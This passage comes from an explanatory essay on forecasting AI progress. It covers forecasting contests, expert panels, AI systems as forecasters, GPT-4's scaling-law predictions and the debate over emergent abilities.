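The scores also depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric to the same kind of data, and their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The paper calls such scores "signals, not forecasts" and cites another study in which no single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well.

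### Ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who built the "Biological Anchors" model, made a much more testable set of predictions in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In each of five fields, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by 31 December, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored all ten predictions early, in August.

| Field | 80% milestone | On 13 August | 20% milestone | On 13 August |
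|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player's win rate in *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video with two characters | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
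| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably met | Make a text adventure or visual novel to match named favourites | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Met in spirit |

Cotra's odds imply about five successes by the end of the year. With three-fifths of the time gone, AI had met three of the milestones, counting the visual novel, or four if the mathematics paper counts, which is roughly what a steady pace would produce. Cotra thought AI was meeting milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, a view that must rest partly on how close she thought AI was to meeting the remaining ones.

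Cotra judged difficulty well within each field, since AI reached no hard milestone before its easier counterpart. She did less well across fields. She gave five tasks the same 80% probability, which implied that they were about equally likely to be achieved, but they turned out to differ widely in difficulty. In July several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad, including on the kind of final problem that none of them had solved a year earlier. Nobody had yet shown an AI arranging a birthday party from start to finish. Cotra thought the party might be possible for anyone willing to spend enough on the setup. She was sure that no AI had yet handled the wedding, because people would pay for that service and she would have heard of the first case. These results fit Moravec's observation that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines.

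Cotra gave several reasons for caution. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them disproportionately easy for AI. People she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic about AI, so beating them is weaker evidence about the field's expectations than it might seem. She had set the two video milestones too close together, and she did much of the scoring with help from two AI models, which disagreed about the party. The wording of one milestone also changed between the two posts. In August, the top *Slay the Spire 2* player has 50 hours of experience, a detail missing in January, but AI fell short under either wording.

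### Why coding came early

The most popular explanation for AI's early success at coding is that a computer can check the answer. A company can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, run tests on each one, and adjust the model to make solutions like those that passed more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it can run continuously without a person grading the solutions. Contest mathematics has the same advantage, because a program can compare a final number with the correct one or verify a formal proof. Planning the seating at a wedding does not, because nobody can repeat the wedding thousands of times to find out which plan works.

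METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides the broadest evidence on the order of automation. It estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks and for Tesla's self-driving software. For the benchmarks, METR assumed that an AI's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks take people longer. Where it had only an overall score, it used the steepness of the curve from its own software tasks, on which each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then found the time horizon that would produce the observed score.

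In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve using a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, these tasks were about two years behind. The horizon for self-driving grew far more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Questions about videos didn't fit the method, because questions about longer videos were hardly any harder for the models.

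Coding and mathematics lead this list, as the checkable-answers explanation predicts. But nearly everything on the list is a benchmark, and METR points out that benchmark tasks are almost always easy to run and score. Computer-use tasks are checkable too, but AI performance on them lagged badly. On the OSWorld benchmark, people score about 73% and typically take under two minutes per task. When *Where's my ten minute AGI?* appeared, the best systems scored a little over 40%, though AI could already search texts that would take a person days to read. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which have little to do with whether the answer can be checked.

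METR's comparison has other weaknesses. METR had to estimate many of the human times, and one of its staff took some of the tests himself to get them. The comparison barely covers management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid jobs in America. People may also build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon.

Comparisons within software are more informative, because the amount of data and the commercial interest vary much less. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easy-to-verify software tasks than on METR's software tasks. METR's tasks are also scored by computer, so easier checking seems to help even among tasks that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge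 the work as a whole.

Plentiful data is another common explanation, and it must be part of the reason, since a model that had never seen code could not write any. But plentiful data has not been enough in other areas. There is more ordinary prose in the world than code, yet Cotra still considered AI agents' writing poor in August 2026. Carmakers have collected enormous amounts of driving data, yet progress was slower in self-driving than in any other area METR measured.

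AI developers are programmers themselves. They know what good code looks like, they use the tools all day, and better tools speed up their own research, so a company has reason to work on coding before law or catering. Programmers' heavy use of Claude fits this account, but they may simply use AI most because it works best for them. Commercial incentives alone can't explain which tasks are automated first, since companies have also had strong incentives to build driverless taxis, and there is a market for wedding planning too.

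### Whether the order was foreseeable

Someone who had applied these explanations in 2013 would probably have improved on Frey and Osborne's table. Code was abundant, tests could check it, and the people who might automate programming understood the work. But the same reasoning would have favoured games even more strongly, because every game has a score, and games took longer to master than the 2016 panel expected. An automatic score is only useful in training if the model sometimes succeeds. A system that fails every attempt gets no information about what to do differently, and in 2013 no system could write even a passable first draft of a typical program. Language models changed that, and a forecaster would have had to foresee them to know when checkable answers would become useful for training.

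It was also hard to predict how much a task's properties, such as ease of verification, would matter. A writer at Redwood Research already believed that AI did better on easily verified tasks and had predicted a fourfold gap in time horizons between these and other tasks, but the later estimate was twentyfold.

By 2026 the order had become easier to predict. METR's comparison, published six months before Cotra made her predictions, showed that AI was improving fastest at contest mathematics, with a doubling time of about three months. It also showed that AI still struggled with the web browsing and clicking involved in organising a party. These results justified giving AI better odds of solving the Olympiad problem than of organising the birthday party.

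## Forecasting contests on mathematics and knowledge tests

Cotra made her predictions alone and graded them herself. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had taken a more formal approach, paying professional forecasters based on how accurately they predicted AI's benchmark scores for each of the next four years.

### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score achieved by 30 June of each year. The two most closely watched benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems for which the model must produce its own answer.

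The combined forecast for June 2022 was 57.1% on MMLU and 12.7% on MATH, where the best model had scored 6.9%. The actual scores were about 68% and 50.3%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both were far out in the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, which Steinhardt had already found surprisingly fast. They did better on the other two benchmarks, slightly underestimating progress on video and overestimating it on images altered to fool the model.

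Hypermind's software was partly to blame, because it limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU score inside his 90% range. He was fairly sure it would not have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without this limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that MATH scores would be above 50.3% in 2026, four years later.

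The MATH forecasts were too low because of a result released on the day of the deadline. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had released the result a day later, the forecasts would have been too high. A sensible distribution would have had one peak near the old record and another, much higher, in case somebody made a serious attempt. Lifland said he would probably have put more weight on high scores if Hypermind had let him combine distributions.

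In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH record that June was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. The Metaculus community did about equally well. The MATH result also fell within Hypermind's range, but its forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

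Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranked himself and Metaculus roughly equal first, ahead of the forecasters on Hypermind. He was judging his own forecasts, and two scores are very little evidence for a ranking. But he had published his reasoning in advance, so he could check it as well as the forecasts. Most of the improvements he had listed happened. He forgot that larger models would also train on more data, and that the next model to set a record might have less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. These oversights pushed his forecast in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

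The contest's rules also lowered the official score. The paper that set the 2023 MATH record included a method that scored about ten points higher, but Steinhardt excluded it because it used disallowed training data. The rules also forbade calculators, which ruled out the 84.3% that GPT-4 scored that August by running code.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Over four stages, they could read each other's arguments and revise their forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the contest rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

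By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened. For the test scores, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the one AI reached.

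| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Early in the tournament, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% in the summer of the tournament, and the superforecasters later raised their forecasts. The AI experts' final median was 80%, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva sooner.

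Experts forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament. Experts did worse on climate technology. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields. If so, their advantage on AI came partly from optimism rather than superior knowledge, because AI did progress rapidly. The same optimism would have made their forecasts less accurate in slower-moving fields.

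### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, had also put odds on an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal. They disagreed about how smoothly AI would progress and wanted a concrete prediction on which they differed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually the sixth. Yudkowsky's probability for gold was at least 16%.

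Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should then give him twice Christiano's weight. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, which would make his weight 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. Christiano stood to gain less because a forecaster who calls an event unlikely deserves only a little credit when it doesn't happen.

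In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Yudkowsky won. His forecast was also better than those of both groups in the tournament. They made their forecasts later, when Minerva's result was available but one of the four Olympiads was already over.

The result may be weak evidence of who forecasts better. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything it had managed. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models could have missed gold. Christiano had anticipated this role for luck. He judged an AI twice as likely to win gold as to solve the hardest problem, partly because it would have four chances at a favorable set. He also cautioned that neither forecaster had thought very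 carefully about the question, so readers could reasonably leave their opinions of both almost unchanged.

### Why skilled forecasters were too low

Skilled forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency or pace of similar events in the past, and adjust it for the case at hand. This works badly when recent progress was slow. The result also depends on which events count as similar. In 2021, researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH, so it had almost no history. A reader of Steinhardt's first report suggested looking at how fast scores on other benchmarks rose after their release. On LAMBADA, a language test, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That comparison would have justified a much wider range of forecasts for MATH, so the use of base rates was not necessarily the problem.

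There is better evidence that many forecasters did not know the field. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU a year ahead was lower than the score Steinhardt thought researchers could get by combining existing work. The superforecasters' early MATH forecasts seem not to have accounted for Minerva. Forecasters can correct such mistakes quickly. In the tournament's later stage, one participant quoted Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

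Distrust of extrapolation seems to have mattered more in later years. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on an expert forecasting panel, examined his own errors in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had not known whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He had also not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In the 2022 tournament, even the median forecast showed no sign of beating simple trend extrapolation across all the resolved questions. But extrapolation would not have helped with the 2021 MATH forecast, because the only score available was 6.9%, and a trend needs more than one.

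Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus contest underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. They expected plenty of investment and effort but seem to have misjudged how much ability these would produce.

The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting experts think the misses since 2022 need no explanation. They argue that AI capabilities rise and fall together, so the misses may amount to one large error, which even good forecasters sometimes make. If the tournament's four AI outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. Linked outcomes also weaken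 the case for trusting the tournament's experts over the superforecasters. Independent outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, and fully linked ones by less than 4 to 1.

The four results must be partly linked, and are probably closer to fully linked than to independent, because better language models drove all of them. That link does not easily explain why people who had seen the first round of misses missed again. Forecasters can adjust to an error once they know about it, as Steinhardt did in 2022. The median forecast in the 2025 AI Digest survey was also fairly close on most benchmarks, which is somewhat encouraging.

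### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in the summer of 2025. Each month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, along with members of the public. Asking the same people repeatedly lets the institute see whether they change their minds and, eventually, whose forecasts were right.

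The panel's forecasts have mostly been too low so far. Few of its questions have reached their deadlines, but AI has already matched or exceeded several of the forecasts.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
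| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected AI to score 33% on it by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that this version of the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. This makes the jump look less dramatic, but the forecast was still much too low.

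Mathematics produced larger surprises. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, for the end of 2026, and most of the panel forecast lower scores. AI reached 94% by September. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. An early success is consistent with the panel's 60% forecast, but Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. Of the five formal forecasts he graded himself on, he found three within his ranges and two much too slow. He also thinks most forecasters were right not to expect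 large effects on employment or economic output yet.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the institute asked respondents in April and May how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance at 80% and, assuming it happens, gave a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. People often quote the 2050 date without its condition, but the experts' two answers together imply about a 40% chance of reaching the milestone by then.

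The time-horizon question in the table came from the same survey. When the survey opened, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a skilled person about an hour and a half. Before it closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which nearly matched the forecasts for the end of the year. Superforecasters also expected AI to reach eight hours sooner than experts did, with a median of 2028 against 2030. Superforecasters no longer reliably expect less from AI than experts do.

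Over nine months, superforecasters and experts both raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much.

The institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched events. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the published report treated the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid", would answer 20% despite giving rapid progress no chance.

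### AI systems as forecasters

AI may eventually make these forecasts itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions about future events, so the answers cannot be in their training data. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. When *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced the test, the best models were only about as accurate as the median forecast from members of the public.

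AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, built by the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and uses one model to combine forecasts from several others. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). Nor did that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, with p-values of about 0.15. There could still be a real difference that these tests did not detect. LEAP's superforecasters had expected AI to beat them on this benchmark in 2028, while its experts had predicted 2030.

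The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare answers to different questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters in the comparison worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams do better. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but the institute also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to recruit superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

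Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are just copying prediction markets. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 ForecastBench entries and found that none reliably beat the price it had been given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who created the winning system, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to the Hindustan Times. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. In Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compared recent tournament successes to exhibition matches, but he had also dropped his earlier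 view that AI could not compete with top forecasters.

There is much less evidence that AI can forecast progress in AI. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) tested six models on questions drawn from 4,760 scientific advances. The models were right about half the time when asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. They also predicted dates that were too late, and GPT-5.4's predictions were late by an average of 9.5 months.

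Both results look worse than they are. The study included only advances that had happened by March 2026, so even a well-calibrated forecaster, who allows for the chance of delay, would predict dates that were too late on average. GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on advances from before its training data ended, which suggests that the yes-or-no questions tested something besides forecasting ability. The models were also older than the best systems on ForecastBench.

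Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting on a task closer to AI research in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, ran the experiments, and asked five models to predict how much each change would help or hurt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

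Bansal and colleagues concluded that all five models underestimate large effects, because an actual change of 2 units corresponded to a prediction of only about 1.2 from Opus. But any forecaster with imperfect information will show this pattern, since some large effects are partly luck. An unbiased forecaster with the same R² as Opus (0.49) would have predicted only about 1 unit. The same figures imply that Opus's predictions were slightly too large, since the actual change averaged about 0.8 units when Opus predicted 1 (0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61).

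Predicting what a whole industry will achieve in a year is much harder than predicting one experiment, and AI forecasters have so far made the same mistake as people when they try. In the summer of 2026, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One missed forecast at 5% proves little, but it suggests that AI forecasters may have picked up the human habit of starting from base rates, which works poorly in this field. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that there is no easy fix. When they instruct an AI forecaster to assume that AI will progress quickly, it raises all its AI-related estimates without really working out what would follow.

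## Predicting GPT-4's coding score from smaller models

The forecasters in these contests had little information besides published scores. A developer can also train small models and use a scaling law to forecast how a large one will perform. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and recorded its forecasts of the model's coding ability before training finished.

### Loss and the power law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The average loss over a large body of text measures how well the model predicts that text, and lower is better. Human forecasters are graded with the same logarithmic score.

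Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a power law as models grow:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The loss follows similar laws for data and computation. Ten times the computation, used efficiently, cuts the loss by about 11%. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must eventually flatten.

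Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted one formula for both parameters and data:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody's next word is completely predictable. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because it is trained on a finite amount of text.

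For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's group traced much of the disagreement to a setting called the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan's group had kept the same for short and long training runs.

To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU. A scaling law predicts the results of one training method, and a better method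 can beat that prediction.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training computation and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. It fitted the three constants to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results, and reported that it was highly accurate.

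Few people care about a model's loss on code, so OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced this benchmark of 164 short Python problems to test Codex. For each problem, the model gets the name of a function and a description of what it should do, then writes the function. It solves the problem if its code passes all the tests, which average about eight per problem. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because the public code used for training already contained solutions to many published problems.

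The problems vary widely in difficulty. Codex succeeded on 90% of attempts at adding 1 to every number in a list, 17% of attempts at adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% of attempts at decoding a string whose characters had been rotated in groups of three.

OpenAI's formula for HumanEval was

−mean[ln(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests. OpenAI took the logarithm of this rate, averaged it over a group of problems, and reversed the sign. The result is a positive number that shrinks towards zero as the model improves. In the formula, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies this number by the same fraction.

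As an invented example, suppose that on one group of problems the number is 3.0 for a model with a millionth of GPT-4's computation, and 1.2 for a model with a thousandth. The thousandfold increase in computation multiplies the number by 0.4, so another should bring it to 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 for GPT-4. If C is 1 for GPT-4, then α is 0.48 and k is about 0.13. The corresponding pass rates are e^(−3.0), e^(−1.2) and e^(−0.48), or 5%, 30% and 62%. Small measurement errors matter when extrapolating this far. If the second model's pass rate were measured as 27% instead of 30%, the forecast for GPT-4 would fall from 62% to 56%.

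OpenAI could not apply the formula to every problem. A model that never solves a problem has a pass rate of zero, and zero has no logarithm. Measuring a tiny pass rate takes a huge number of attempts. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It fitted the formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended.

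The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where GPT-4 scored very close to the forecast. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. It gives no numerical error for any group, so nobody outside the company can tell how close those other forecasts were.

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the full benchmark, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's score, and the formula does not directly give one. It averages the logarithms of pass rates, which produces a geometric mean, which low values pull down sharply. For example, two problems with pass rates of 99% and 5% have an ordinary average of 52% but a geometric mean of 22%. Grouping problems of similar difficulty reduces the difference between the two averages, but the score also includes the 15 missing problems.

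Forecasting across a thousandfold increase in computation is still impressive, and most of the contest forecasters attempted much smaller extrapolations. But OpenAI chose which forecasts to describe, and it claimed to have predicted only "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance. The problems it left out were the ones most likely to reveal a new ability. Outsiders could not have made the forecast, because OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training computation.

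The report itself gives an example of a task that defied the trend, Hindsight Neglect, which came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, and the model must judge whether the person was right to take the bet. Someone who risks $100 on a 10% chance of winning $5 has made a bad bet even if he wins. But in the worked examples that the model sees first, good bets always win and bad ones always lose, so judging by the outcome gives the right answer every time. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so a line fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further drop.

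### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Hindsight Neglect was one of many tasks on which small models' scores poorly predicted those of larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these tasks and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

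One of their cases shows how this can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the reason and proposed trying a different one. Google later beat chance by training PaLM, a model with much the same design but about three times as large as GPT-3.

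Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer takes n steps, such as writing each digit of a sum, and the model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent and the answer counts only when every step is right, the score is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step (p) | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right | Average errors in 20 steps |
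|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% | 8 |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

Accuracy per step rises almost evenly down the table. On a test of 100 twenty-step problems, the first three models would probably score zero, the fourth would solve about one, and the last would solve 82. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly, but counting the errors would show that they fell steadily.

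Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models scored slightly better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Those rules are also two of the most common ways to score a task, which makes the figure less striking.

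The argument helps explain why OpenAI's formula worked. The logarithm of pⁿ is n times the logarithm of p, so taking logarithms undoes the multiplication that makes scores jump. If the loss on the answer's tokens follows a power law, then −ln(pass rate) should follow one too. The argument also explains why OpenAI had to exclude the hardest problems. A model with 50% accuracy per step solves a twenty-step problem about once in a million attempts, so a thousand attempts are too few to measure its progress.

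The jump still matters even if the underlying progress is smooth. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so the strict score is often the one that matters to users. But forecasters can measure the underlying progress while the strict score is still zero.

Scoring also can't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already noted that many of their cases were classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored MMLU and a second exam benchmark, C-Eval, by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. By November 2026, researchers had also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures during single training runs, according to the survey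 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The survey concludes that scoring accounts for some reported cases and not others, which seems right. That leaves forecasters with no reliable way to tell in advance whether a jump on a given task would be due to scoring.

### Predicting other test scores

OpenAI worked with one family of models, all trained in the same way, and a test that suited its formula. Other researchers have tried to predict scores on many tasks, often using models that different companies trained in different ways. Owen (2024) fitted curves relating training computation to benchmark scores across several such families, even though some families score much higher than others with the same computation.

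Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided that problem. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on about eight standard benchmarks. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of computation. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the three factors to the score they wanted to predict.

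Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their curves to the 47 weaker models and tested them on the 30 stronger ones. The curves predicted several of Wei and colleagues' "emergent" tasks well, sometimes from models that scored barely above chance. The curves also predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents from the scores of weaker models, and programming ability contributed much to those predictions. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up.

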